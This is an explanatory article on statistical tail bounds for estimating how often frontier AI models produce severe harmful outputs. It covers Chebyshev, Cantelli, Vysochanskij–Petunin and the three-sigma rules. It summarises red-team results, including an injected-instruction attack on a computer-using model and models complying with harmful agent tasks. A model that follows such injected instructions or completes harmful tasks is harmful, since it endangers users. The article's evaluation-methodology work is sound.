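# Chebyshev-type bounds and three-sigma rules for estimating how often frontier AI models produce severe harmful outputs

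## What is being estimated, and why the samples are too small

A large language model answers a text prompt by choosing words one after another, partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Developers train frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, to refuse harmful requests. They usually refuse, but a model that has declined a thousand times to explain how to make a dangerous chemical may explain it on the next try. Anyone deciding whether to release such a model has to estimate how often this will happen from a test that produced few severe outputs or none.

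Two old statistical tools seem well suited to estimating how often a frontier AI model produces severe harmful outputs. Chebyshev's inequality, a nineteenth-century result, limits the fraction of any set of values that can lie far from the average. The three-sigma rule, familiar from factory quality control, gives a much smaller fraction, but only if the values follow a bell curve. A tester has to decide what to count before either tool is useful.

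### Red-team tests and their judges

In a red-team evaluation, testers send a model prompts chosen to elicit harmful outputs, and a judge scores each output or labels it as harmful or not. The judge may be a person, a program that searches for telling phrases, or another language model (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026, *Comparison requires valid measurement*). The main result is usually the attack success rate, the fraction of attacks that the judge counts as successful.

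Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran a typical test of this kind in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. One request asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. A judge model gave every output a severity score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, with higher scores for more harmful outputs. An output is severe when its score reaches a chosen threshold, and the researchers called an output harmful at 0.75 or above.

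The harm rate is the probability that one output, drawn under stated conditions, is severe. The conditions matter a great deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The judge flagged 5.33% of responses when testers reached the model directly, and 0.47% when they reached it through Anthropic's consumer site, where a standing set of instructions precedes every conversation. The underlying model was the same and the rate fell by a factor of eleven. (Neither figure is a rate of severe harm. Anthropic grades this test conservatively, and many flagged responses discouraged the dangerous act but gave too much procedural detail.)

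The choice of prompts affects the estimated rate at least as much. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations built around cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A harm rate on such prompts is still a valid probability. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests treating a red team as a process that produces inputs, and asking how likely that process is to produce one that leads to catastrophe. But neither probability is the rate of harm that the public will encounter.

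### Per output, per prompt, or over all use

"How often" has at least three meanings in this literature, and they can differ by orders of magnitude on the same data.

A tester can measure the rate of severe outputs per output, by dividing severe outputs by all outputs, or per prompt, by counting the prompts that produced at least one severe output. The per-prompt figure depends heavily on the number of tries. In a test reported in Anthropic's system card, an automated attacker planted malicious instructions in material that Claude Fable 5.1 would read while operating a computer, making 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.07%. They fell in different scenarios, so the attacker succeeded at least once in two of the 14 scenarios, or 14%.

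More tries raise the per-prompt figure even when the model stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported 89% success for its own attack, using 392 outputs per prompt, and 31% for a rival's, using one. A prompt with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392, so the two percentages measured different things. Angell and colleagues found the same effect in their five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most probable answer to each of 313 requests, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% drew at least one. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 63.9%.

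The rate over all use is how often severe outputs occur in the traffic a deployed model receives, most of which is harmless. OpenAI estimates this before release with a method called deployment simulation. OpenAI takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how many of the new replies are bad. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the method predicts misbehaviour rates substantially better than the alternatives for behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of 1.5 or more between models.

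Unless stated otherwise, "harm rate" means the per-output probability, which is fixed but unknown. The fraction of severe outputs in a test is an estimate of this rate that varies from one run of the test to the next.

### Two quantities, two sigmas

A red-team test involves two random quantities: the severity score of a single output and the observed fraction of severe outputs in the whole sample. Both have a mean and a spread, and people apply "three sigma" to both, which causes a lot of confusion.

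Suppose a judge scores 1,000 outputs on the StrongREJECT scale, and 940 score 0, 40 score 0.25, 15 score 0.5, four score 0.75 and one scores 1. The mean, or average, is 0.0215. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here about 0.0090. The standard deviation, written σ (sigma), is the square root of the variance, here about 0.095, and measures the spread in the same units as the scores.

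The normal distribution is the symmetrical bell curve that arises when many small independent influences add up. About 68% of normally distributed values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, 95% within two, and 99.73% within three. The remaining 0.27% is a tail probability, the probability that a value lies beyond a given distance from the mean.

Three sigma above the mean score is 0.0215 + 3 × 0.095, or about 0.31. If the scores were normally distributed, fewer than three outputs in 1,000 would lie more than three sigma from the mean. In the sample, 20 in 1,000 do, all on the high side. The threshold for a severe output, 0.75, is 7.7 standard deviations above the mean. A normal distribution would put about one value in a hundred trillion that high, but the sample has five in a thousand. Harm scores fit a normal distribution poorly because most cluster at zero and a few are high.

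If five of 1,000 outputs are severely harmful, the observed fraction is 0.5%, but another 1,000 might contain three or eight. The standard deviation of the observed fraction is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the harm rate and n is the number of independent outputs. With p at 0.5% and n at 1,000, this is 0.22 percentage points, so the three-sigma interval around the estimate runs from −0.17% to 1.17%.

This band shows how much the estimated rate would vary by chance from sample to sample, not how harmful any single output is. It narrows as the sample grows. With 100,000 outputs it would be a tenth as wide, while the σ of the scores would stay at about 0.095.

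The negative lower end suggests that the normal curve fits poorly here, since a rate can't be below zero. The curve describes a fraction well only when the sample contains many severe outputs. Published results can have the same problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1's harmless-response rate on child-safety requests is 99.90%, plus or minus 0.15%, a range that extends above 100%.

It is useful to keep the scores as well as the yes/no labels, because even a sample with no severe outputs has a mean score and a spread, which carry some information about how close the model came to producing one. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) also defines a rare event using a score, as an extreme value of some score computed on the output. The paper scored reading difficulty in a tiny model trained on children's stories. How much we can infer about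 the far tail from the mean and spread is a separate question.

### What a 95% limit means

The observed fraction of harmful outputs varies from sample to sample, so a careful tester also reports an upper limit on the true harm rate, with a confidence level. A 95% upper limit comes from a procedure that, over repeated tests, produces a number at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time.

An exercise on OpenAI's alignment blog shows how sample size determines the upper limit a tester can put on an event's rate. The researchers took roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had five OpenAI models each write a new final reply. One event in a sample of that size corresponds to a rate of 0.001%. If the true rate is about 0.003%, the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one event. A tester who sees none can therefore report,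 with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.003%.

The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct limit, not the probability that this particular model's rate is below 0.003%. If a hundred models each have a true rate slightly above 0.003%, and a tester checks 100,000 outputs from each, about 95 of the tests will turn up at least one event. The other five will turn up none, and the tester will wrongly report that those five models have rates below 0.003%. The procedure has erred in five cases out of a hundred, as the 95% level allows, but the limit is wrong for every model with a clean result. To get a probability about one particular model, the tester would have to add an assumption about how common safe and unsafe models were to begin with, which the 95% does not include.

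### The arithmetic of scale

Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). ChatGPT alone received about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, or 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The current figure is probably higher, because the number of weekly users has grown a good deal since then.

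At a harm rate of one in a million, 2.5 billion outputs a day would include 2,500 severe ones on average, or about one every 35 seconds. At smaller volumes, the daily count varies more relative to the average. A service that answers exactly a million queries a day at this rate has a 63% chance of producing at least one severe output on a given day, and on some days it will produce two or three.

The table shows what a test of 1,000 outputs can detect, assuming independent draws and the same harm rate in testing and in use.

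| True harm rate | Chance of at least one severe output in 1,000 | Outputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Severe outputs per day at 2.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | about 300 | 25 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | about 30,000 | 250,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | about 3 million | 2,500 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | about 300 million | 25 |

At a rate of one in a million, 999 tests out of 1,000 find no severe harmful outputs. The last column assumes that the tested prompts resemble ordinary traffic. Red-team prompts are much more adversarial, so multiplying a red-team rate by 2.5 billion does not give a valid forecast. The middle columns hold for any source of prompts.

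Even very large tests can miss rare behaviours. AlgeriaTech, a news site, reports that OpenAI's deployment simulation cannot reliably detect behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that rate would still occur 12,500 times a day in ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic. Alignment Research Center notes that even billions of samples might not contain a single instance of the rarest events. Such events can still matter, and Jones and colleagues consider harms for which a single failure could be catastrophic.

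### A loose guarantee or a tight assumption

So to estimate rates that the sample was too small to show, the tester must either accept a weak bound or make a strong assumption. Chebyshev's inequality requires only a finite variance, and guarantees that at most one value in nine, about 11%, lies three or more standard deviations from the mean. The three-sigma rule gives 0.27%, about forty times lower, but assumes the values are normally distributed. In the invented sample above, the true share was 2%, which is well below Chebyshev's limit but about seven times the three-sigma figure.

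Jones and colleagues have evidence that estimates from real data can err in the same direction. They estimated the probability that each of many prompts would draw out dangerous information if sent repeatedly, then tried to forecast the worst prompt in a much larger set. One method, which transformed the probabilities and fitted a normal curve to all the prompts, underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for a method that used only the riskiest prompts in the test. Underestimating is the more dangerous error, and an unbiased forecast would do it about half the time.

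The guaranteed limit, by contrast, is reliable but too loose. A ceiling of one in nine is of very little use to a developer worried about one harmful output in a million.

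## What each bound promises, and under which conditions

Chebyshev's limit of one in nine follows from Markov's inequality, which uses only the mean. Savage (1961), in *Probability Inequalities of the Tchebycheff Type*, collected thirteen such inequalities for statisticians at the US National Bureau of Standards. He found it "a little surprising" that Markov's, the simplest of them, contained so many of the others.

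Each of these inequalities gives an upper bound on a tail probability that holds for every distribution in a class. The more distributions an assumption excludes, the tighter the bound can be.

### Markov's inequality

Suppose a quantity X is never negative and has mean μ. Markov's inequality limits how often X can reach any positive level a:

P(X ≥ a) ≤ μ/a

To prove it, we replace every value of X at or above a with a, and every value below a with zero. This raises no value, so it can't raise the mean. The new mean is a × P(X ≥ a), because the only nonzero value is a, which occurs with probability P(X ≥ a). So a × P(X ≥ a) is at most μ, and dividing by a gives the result.

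If the mean severity score on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.02, at most 4% of outputs can score 0.5 or more, because any larger share would raise the mean above 0.02.

The inequality becomes an equality when X takes only the values 0 and a, because the replacement then changes nothing. In the example, 4% of outputs would score exactly 0.5 and the other 96% would score 0. Statisticians call a distribution that reaches a bound extremal. Because this extremal distribution exists, nobody can lower the bound without an assumption that excludes it. Savage likewise notes that there may be a better inequality if the extremal case is known to be impossible.

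### Chebyshev's inequality

Markov's inequality ignores how far the values spread. To bring the spread in, apply it to the squared distance from the mean, (X − μ)². This is never negative, and its mean is the variance, σ², by definition. A value lies k or more standard deviations from the mean exactly when its squared distance is at least k²σ², so

P(|X − μ| ≥ kσ) = P((X − μ)² ≥ k²σ²) ≤ σ²/(k²σ²) = 1/k²

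Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at most 1/k² of a distribution lies k or more standard deviations from its mean. At k = 3 the bound is 1/9, or 11.1%. At k = 1 or less it is 100% or more, so it gives no information. The only condition is a finite variance, which any score on a bounded scale has.

The variance σ² is the average squared distance from the mean. A value at least 3σ from the mean contributes at least 9σ² to that average, so at most one value in nine can lie that far out. Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, note that equality requires every value to lie either at the mean or exactly k standard deviations from it. For k = 3, the extremal distribution therefore puts 16 values in 18 at the mean, one in 18 exactly 3σ above it and one in 18 exactly 3σ below.

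Chebyshev's bound of 1/k² is exact only when every value lies either at the mean or exactly k standard deviations from it. In real data, most values differ slightly from the mean, which adds to the variance without adding to the tail, and the values in the tail usually lie more than k standard deviations out. The true tail probability is therefore nearly always smaller than 1/k².

Chebyshev published the inequality in 1867, in a proof of the law of large numbers, but the French statistician Irénée-Jules Bienaymé had obtained it in 1853. According to Ion and colleagues, Bienaymé's version was hidden in a discussion of the method of least squares.

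### Cantelli's inequality

A tester looking for severe outputs cares only about scores above the mean. Chebyshev's inequality covers deviations in both directions, so it also allows for low scores. Francesco Paolo Cantelli published the one-sided version in 1928.

Write Z for the number of standard deviations by which X exceeds its mean, so that Z has mean 0 and variance 1. Now add some number u, zero or larger, to every value. If Z is at least k, then (Z + u)² is at least (k + u)². The mean of (Z + u)² is 1 + u², because the cross term 2uZ averages to zero. Markov's inequality then gives

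P(Z ≥ k) ≤ (1 + u²)/(k + u)²

This holds for every u, so we can pick the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. With u = 0 the result is Chebyshev's 1/k². The minimum comes at u = 1/k, where the expression simplifies to

P(Z ≥ k) ≤ 1/(1 + k²)

At k = 3, u is 1/3 and the bound is (10/9)/(100/9), or 10%. This is slightly lower than Chebyshev's 11.1%, and the difference shrinks as k grows.

The extremal distribution again takes only two values. One is k standard deviations above the mean and has probability 1/(1 + k²), and the other is 1/k standard deviations below the mean. For k = 3, the probability is 1/10 at 3σ above the mean and 9/10 at σ/3 below it.

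Cantelli's bound is exact for yes/no labels, which red-team testers produce all the time. Suppose a judge labels harmful outputs 1 and harmless ones 0, and the harm rate is 10%. The mean label is 0.1 and the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3, so a harmful output lies exactly three standard deviations above the mean. At that distance Cantelli's formula gives a bound of 10%, which equals the harm rate. For any harm rate p, the label 1 lies √((1−p)/p) standard deviations above the mean, and putting this number into the formula returns p. The bound is therefore of no use for such labels, since the tester has to know p to work out the mean.

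### What a single peak adds: Gauss's inequality

The distribution that attains Chebyshev's bound has three spikes, and the one that attains Cantelli's has two. Many natural quantities instead have a smooth distribution with one hump. Gauss showed in the 1820s how much the bound improves for such distributions.

The density of a distribution is the curve whose area over any interval gives the probability of landing there. A distribution is single-peaked if its density rises to one peak, called the mode, and falls after it. Gauss measured distances from the mode instead of the mean. Let ν be the mode and τ² the mean squared distance from it, which equals σ² + (μ − ν)². Then for any distance r,

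P(|X − ν| ≥ r) ≤ 4τ²/(9r²) if r is at least √(4/3)τ, or about 1.155τ

P(|X − ν| ≥ r) ≤ 1 − r/(√3τ) if r is smaller

At the larger distances, which matter most for rare events, the bound is 4/9 of what Chebyshev's argument would give. It is smaller because a single-peaked distribution can't have its values concentrated exactly at the limit. If it has any density at a distance r, it must have at least as much everywhere between there and the mode, and its tail must continue beyond r.

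*The Three Sigma Rule* (Pukelsheim, 1994) goes through three proofs. The simplest, from Harald Cramér's 1946 textbook, compares the distribution with a rectangle. Cramér folds the distribution at its mode, so that only the distance from the mode matters. The folded density, g, never increases with that distance.

Begin with the case in which g is flat from 0 to some distance s and zero after that, with s greater than r. The share of the distribution beyond r is 1 − r/s, and the mean squared distance is s²/3. Gauss's inequality then amounts to

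1 − r/s ≤ 4s²/(27r²)

Multiplying both sides by s and subtracting the left from the right gives 4(s − 3r/2)²(s + 3r)/(27r²). This is a square times positive terms, so it is never negative, and it is zero when s = 3r/2. The worst rectangle therefore extends to 1.5 times the limit and has a third of its area beyond the limit.

The rectangle inequality extends to any falling density g. We reshape the part of g beyond r into a rectangle of height g(r) that starts at r and has the same area, then extend the rectangle back to zero at the same height. The resulting box contributes no more to the mean squared distance than g does, because g is at least as high as the box before r, and beyond r the box keeps the area as close to r as a density no higher than g(r) can. The box's total area may be less than one, but the inequality still holds because both sides scale in proportion to the height. The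 box's contribution is at most τ², so the tail is at most 4τ²/(9r²).

The formula for shorter distances comes from plotting the share of the distribution beyond r against r. Because the density is falling, the curve starts at 1 and gets less and less steep, so it lies below any straight line drawn from its starting point to a later point on or above it. The best such line is tangent to the curve 4τ²/(9r²) at r = 1.155τ, where both formulas give one third.

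For the larger distances, the extremal distribution has a spike at the mode and spreads the rest of its probability evenly out to 3r/2 on either side. For the smaller distances, it is uniform from √3τ below the mode to √3τ above it.

### Moving the centre: the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality

Gauss's inequality requires the position of the mode, and testers usually have a better idea of the mean. In 1980 two mathematicians in Kiev, D. F. Vysochanskij and Yu. I. Petunin, showed that the factor 4/9 survives if distances start from the mean. In fact it survives for any centre at all. Let α be the centre and ρ² the mean squared distance from it. For a single-peaked distribution, in the form that Pukelsheim proves,

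P(|X − α| ≥ r) ≤ 4ρ²/(9r²) if r is at least √(8/3)ρ, or about 1.633ρ

P(|X − α| ≥ r) ≤ 4ρ²/(3r²) − 1/3 if r is smaller

With the centre at the mean, ρ is just σ, and the bound at k standard deviations is 4/(9k²) for every k above about 1.63. At k = 3 it is 4/81, or 4.9%. (The abstract of Vysočanskiĭ and Petunin (1982), in *On a Gauss inequality for the unimodal distributions*, gives the 4/9 formula for an arbitrary centre from k = 2 upwards, so Pukelsheim's range is a little wider.)

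The proof depends on how far the mode lies from the chosen centre. Suppose the centre is at zero and the mode is to its right, and let h be the average density between 0 and r.

If the density falls below h before r, the mode is fairly near zero, and Pukelsheim moves it to zero. He flattens the density to height h between zero and the point where it drops below h, and puts the leftover area in a thin spike next to zero. This doesn't change the density beyond r in either direction, so the tail probability stays the same. The mean squared distance from zero does not increase, except by an amount that vanishes as the spike gets thinner. The new distribution peaks at zero, so Gauss's inequality applies and bounds the tail probability by 4ρ²/(9r²).

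If instead the density is still at or above h when it reaches r, a good deal of the probability inside the limits lies well away from zero. Pukelsheim shows that its mean squared distance is at least r²/4. Everything outside the limits has a squared distance of at least r². Writing P for the probability outside,

ρ² ≥ r²P + (r²/4)(1 − P)

and solving for P gives 4ρ²/(3r²) − 1/3. A tester doesn't know which of the two situations holds, so the bound has to be the larger of the two results. They cross at r = 1.633ρ, where both equal one sixth.

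The distribution that attains the bound at three standard deviations has 85.2% of its values exactly at the mean, and spreads the other 14.8% evenly between −4.5σ and +4.5σ. A third of that even stretch, or 4.9% of the whole, lies beyond 3σ. (For shorter distances and an arbitrary centre, the worst case has its spike at the limit itself, r, with the remaining probability spread evenly from −r/2 to r.)

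### The one-sided version

Mathieu Mercadier and Frank Strobel wanted a bound for financial losses, where, as with harm, only one direction is bad. In Mercadier and Strobel (2021), in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*, they repeated Cantelli's trick of shifting the centre by u, but applied the Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality where Cantelli's argument uses Markov's. The best shift is again 1/k standard deviations, and the result for single-peaked distributions is

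P(X − μ ≥ kσ) ≤ 4/(9(1 + k²)) if k is at least √(5/3), or about 1.29

P(X − μ ≥ kσ) ≤ 4/(3(1 + k²)) − 1/3 if k is smaller

At three standard deviations (k = 3), this bound is 4/90, or 4.4%. Ion and colleagues describe the distribution that attains it, which puts 86.7% of the probability at a single point a third of a standard deviation below the mean and spreads the rest evenly from there up to 4.67 standard deviations above the mean. For k below 1.29, the single point is at the limit, k standard deviations above the mean, and the rest of the probability is spread evenly below it.

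Mercadier and Strobel also checked the bound against daily share prices for 1,748 companies in 44 countries. They compared the loss that a share exceeded on 1% of recent days with the bound's figure for a 1% tail, which is 6.59 standard deviations. The observed loss never exceeded the bound in over 21 million comparisons. Their tests did not reject the hypothesis of a single peak for 96% of the quarterly return series, though they rejected normality for nearly half. These comparisons test the bound at 1% on share prices. It has not been tested on harm scores, whose distribution looks very different.

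### Where the single-peak assumption fails

The Vysochanskij–Petunin bound doesn't require a formula for the distribution, but it does require the distribution to be unimodal, and the distribution of harm data often isn't. The bound is therefore not quite distribution-free, although people often describe it that way.

Yes/no labels are the clearest case. With a harm rate of 10%, 10% of outputs lie three standard deviations above the mean, more than double the 4.4% that the one-sided bound allows. The labels fail the single-peak condition even though their bar chart falls from a tall bar at 0 to a short one at 1, because the condition concerns densities. By the definition that Ion and colleagues use, a single-peaked distribution can have at most one value with positive probability, and that value must be the mode. Scores from a judge limited to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 also fail the condition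 unless every output gets the same score.

A finely graded score, such as a judge's estimate of the probability that an output is harmful, could satisfy the single-peak condition. But a model that nearly always refuses, and complies fully when it complies at all, will have a second peak at the top of the scale. Testers are looking for that peak, yet it may be so small that a sample of a thousand outputs contains no trace of it. Assuming a single peak can therefore rule out in advance the behavior they want to measure. Chebyshev's and Cantelli's inequalities don't require this assumption.

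### The bounds side by side

The table gives the largest share of a distribution that can lie three or more standard deviations from its mean. The figures for symmetric distributions come from the overview by Ion and colleagues. The last row gives the actual share for a normal distribution rather than an upper bound.

| What the tester assumes | Either side of the mean | Above the mean only |
|---|---|---|
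| Finite variance | 11.1% (Chebyshev) | 10% (Cantelli) |
| Symmetric | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| Single-peaked | 4.9% (Vysochanskij–Petunin) | 4.4% (Mercadier and Strobel) |
| Symmetric and single-peaked | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| Normal | 0.27% | 0.135% |

Assuming symmetry only halves the two-sided figure, and a score that is mostly zero with a few high values isn't symmetric, so those two rows are of little use to a tester.

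At three standard deviations, the general bounds are weak but not unreasonable. They are much weaker at the rates that matter in deployment. The next table shows, conversely, how many standard deviations from the mean a threshold must lie for each method to give a tail probability at or below a given value.

| Method | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
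| Cantelli | 9.95 | about 100 | about 1,000 |
| Vysochanskij–Petunin | 6.7 | 67 | 667 |
| Normal, both sides | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| Normal, one side | 2.3 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Chebyshev's bound falls with the square of the distance from the mean, so making the bound a hundred times smaller requires a threshold ten times further out. If the distribution has a single peak, the required distance is a third shorter, but the bound still falls with the square of the distance. The normal density falls roughly like e^(−k²/2), where k is the distance in standard deviations, so moving the threshold out by two or three standard deviations reduces the tail probability from one in a hundred to one in a million.

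On a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold can lie 1,000 standard deviations above the mean only if σ is below 0.001. The invented sample of 1,000 scores had a σ of 0.095, so the threshold would have to be about 95, and no threshold between 0 and 1 could bring Chebyshev's limit close to one in a million.

Knowing more about the distribution allows a tighter bound. Savage lists an inequality, under Pearson's name, that applies Markov's argument to higher powers of the distance from the mean. With the fourth power, the probability of a value more than k standard deviations from the mean is at most the mean of (X − μ)⁴ divided by k⁴σ⁴. For a normal distribution that mean is 3σ⁴, and for any distribution that matches it, the bound falls below one in a million at 42 standard deviations. Chebyshev's inequality needs 1,000 standard deviations to reach that level, while a normal distribution needs only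 4.9. However, the mean fourth power depends so heavily on the few most extreme values that a sample without any severe outputs is of little use for estimating it.

### Two rules called "three-sigma"

The usual three-sigma rule applies to the normal distribution, in which 99.73% of values lie within three standard deviations of the mean. Fisher (1925) wrote in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* that a larger deviation occurs "only once in 370 trials". The probability of a deviation that large in one chosen direction is half that, or one in 741.

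*Justification of the 3σ Rule for Unimodal Distributions* (Vysochanskij and Petunin, 1980) proves a different three-sigma rule, that at least 95% of any single-peaked distribution lies within three standard deviations of the mean. Pukelsheim also uses the name in this sense. This version allows a tail of just under 5%, about 18 times the 0.27% in the stronger version. A reader who finds "by the three-sigma rule" in a safety evaluation has to check which figure the writer used, because a proof of the weaker rule does not support the stronger one.

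The practice of setting limits at three sigma comes from manufacturing. Around 1920, engineers at Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System, noticed that adjusting a machine after every deviation could make its output more variable. They needed a way to tell when to adjust it. In 1924, Walter Shewhart, a physicist there, devised the control chart, a plot of successive measurements with a line above and a line below the average. A point outside the lines meant that someone should look for a cause. This account comes from *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, 2008).

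Shewhart chose the number three on economic grounds, not from the normal curve. In his 1931 book, *Economic Control of Quality*, he cited Chebyshev's inequality for limits at t standard deviations, noted that t still had to be chosen, and reported that in his experience t = 3 was "an acceptable economic value". He was weighing the cost of searching for nonexistent faults against the cost of missing real ones. American standards bodies adopted his limits in the 1930s and 1940s. British ones preferred limits set by probability, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm on each side.

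The two conventions nearly agree for averages. *Economic Control of Quality* notes that averages of as few as four measurements are approximately normal, whatever the distribution of the single measurements. The conventions disagree for failure counts, whose distribution has a long right tail, so false alarms above the upper limit occur more often than one time in a thousand. According to the *Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography*, Shewhart accepted this partly because three-sigma limits don't depend on an assumed distribution.

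That was sensible for a factory. If the true false-alarm rate was 1% rather than the 0.27% given by the normal curve, an engineer inspected a machine unnecessarily a few more times a year. But someone estimating a harm rate is trying to measure the tail itself, so the same error would make their estimate wrong by the same factor. The normal figure is also least reliable for failure counts, and the number of severe outputs in a test is a failure count.

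### The mean and standard deviation must be known

Every inequality here assumes that the mean and standard deviation (σ) of the full distribution are known, or, for Gauss's inequality, the mode and the spread around it. The full distribution is what a tester would see after sampling the model forever. If the tester uses the mean and σ of a finite sample instead, without correcting for estimation error, the bound is only approximate and no longer guaranteed. It can understate how often severe outputs occur, because a sample that happens to miss these rare outputs has a mean and σ that are too low.

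Savage offers two ways to get a valid bound. One is to replace σ with an upper limit on it, which weakens the bound. For example, the σ of a score between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5, but using 0.5 makes Chebyshev's inequality useless, because three standard deviations would then be 1.5, more than the length of the scale. A tester who has run the same evaluation on many similar models may be able to justify a smaller limit.

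Savage also suggests treating the sample as a complete population. The inequalities then hold exactly, with the sample's own mean and σ. But anyone can count directly how many scores in the sample lie beyond a given distance, and the guarantee does not extend to the next output.

The standard deviation of the observed fraction of severe outputs, √(p(1−p)/n), also depends on the harm rate p that the tester is trying to find, so getting an upper confidence limit on p takes a further step.

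In *Economic Control of Quality* (1931), Shewhart imagined estimating a defect rate of about 1% from five observations. The observed fraction of defects would be no use in so small a sample. The mean and standard deviation might help, but getting a defect rate from them required an assumption about the form of the distribution. Without that assumption, he wrote, Chebyshev's inequality could supply bounds within which the rate was likely to lie. He said "likely" because the mean and standard deviation were estimated from the same five observations.

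## Bounding severe outputs from the mean and spread of severity scores

Some evaluations publish the mean and standard deviation of a model's severity scores but not the individual scores, for instance because the outputs are too dangerous to share. A reader then can't count the severe outputs but can use the mean and standard deviation to bound how often they occur.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge scores a model's outputs from 0 to 1, and an output is severe at 0.75 or above. The developer reports a mean score of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05. We assume for now that both are exact for the full distribution. The threshold is 0.74 above the mean, or k = 14.8 standard deviations.

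| Method | Calculation | Severe outputs per million |
|---|---|---|
| Markov | 0.01/0.75 | at most 13,300 |
| Cantelli | 1/(1 + 14.8²) | at most 4,540 |
| Vysochanskij–Petunin, one-sided | 4/(9(1 + 14.8²)) | at most 2,020 |
| Normal distribution | upper tail beyond 14.8σ | effectively zero |

If scores are never negative, a reader who has only the mean can still use Markov's inequality. It gives a lower limit than Cantelli's when the threshold is close to the mean. *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables* (2016) puts the crossover at μ + σ²/μ, which is 0.26 here. Markov's limit is the best possible below that point and Cantelli's is the best possible above it, so a reader who also has the standard deviation can compute both and keep the lower.

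Cantelli's upper bound of 4,540 can't be lowered without more information. If 4,540 outputs in a million scored exactly 0.75 and the rest scored 0.0066, the mean and standard deviation would match the developer's figures, and every score would be within the scale's range.

The reader often also knows which scores the judge can give. If the only possible scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, then for a score x, the expression x(x − 0.25)/0.375 equals 0 when x is 0 or 0.25, one third when x is 0.5, 1 when x is 0.75 and 2 when x is 1. It is never negative, and it is at least 1 for every severe output, so its mean can't be lower than the harm rate. The mean of x² is σ² + μ², or 0.0026, and a quarter of the mean score is 0.0025. The harm rate is therefore at most (0.0026 − 0.0025)/0.375, or 267 per million.

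That is 17 times lower than Cantelli's limit and requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. But it depends on the small difference between two nearly equal numbers. If σ were 0.054, which a developer might round to 0.05, the limit would be 1,380 per million.

Rounding matters less for Cantelli's limit. A mean reported as 0.01 could be as high as 0.015, and a σ reported as 0.05 could be as high as 0.055. It is careful to use these upper values, which raise the limit from 4,540 to 5,570.

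Using the wrong standard deviation is a much worse mistake. The calculation needs the σ of single scores, and published tables don't always give it. In *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), where several language models score medical answers for harm, one column headed σ gives the standard deviation of three dataset means. If a reader of the example used the standard error of the mean instead, which for 1,000 outputs is 0.05/√1,000, or 0.0016, the threshold would appear to be 468 standard deviations away. Cantelli's formula would then give 4.6 severe outputs per million, a thousand times too low.

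### A distribution that breaks the single-peak limit

The Vysochanskij–Petunin limit is less than half of Cantelli's, but it holds only if the scores have a single peak, which a reader can't check from the mean and spread alone. It is also slightly higher than it needs to be here, because the distribution that Ion and colleagues give as its worst case would extend to a score of 1.12, past the top of the scale.

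Consider a model whose outputs score as follows:

- 88.4% score exactly 0.
- 11.3% are spread evenly between 0 and 0.134.
- 0.3% score 0.8.

The mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.05, as in the example. The model produces 3,000 severe outputs per million, which is within Cantelli's limit of 4,540 but about 50% above the Vysochanskij–Petunin limit of 2,020. The first two groups alone would satisfy the single-peak condition, since their density is highest at 0 and never rises after that. The small group at 0.8 adds a second peak and accounts for every severe output.

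Harm scores could easily look like this if a model nearly always refuses but otherwise complies in full. A capable model tends to finish a task competently once it starts, so few replies may fall between refusal and full compliance.

### Evidence from published scores

Models with similar average scores can behave very differently. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested eight models on AgentHarm, a benchmark of 176 multi-step tasks for models that use software tools. A judge scored each run from 0 to 1 by how much of the harmful task the model completed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.2 had almost the same mean, 0.102 and 0.101, so Markov's inequality gives almost the same limit on the share of high-scoring runs for both. But Haiku refused 88.6% of the tasks, while GPT 5.2 refused 48.9%.

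If every refused run scored 0, Haiku's other 20 runs must have averaged about 0.90, and GPT 5.2's other 90 runs about 0.20. Haiku's scores would then have two peaks, one at 0 and one near the top of the scale. GPT 5.2's scores might be spread over the lower part of the scale, or they might mix many failures with a few complete successes.

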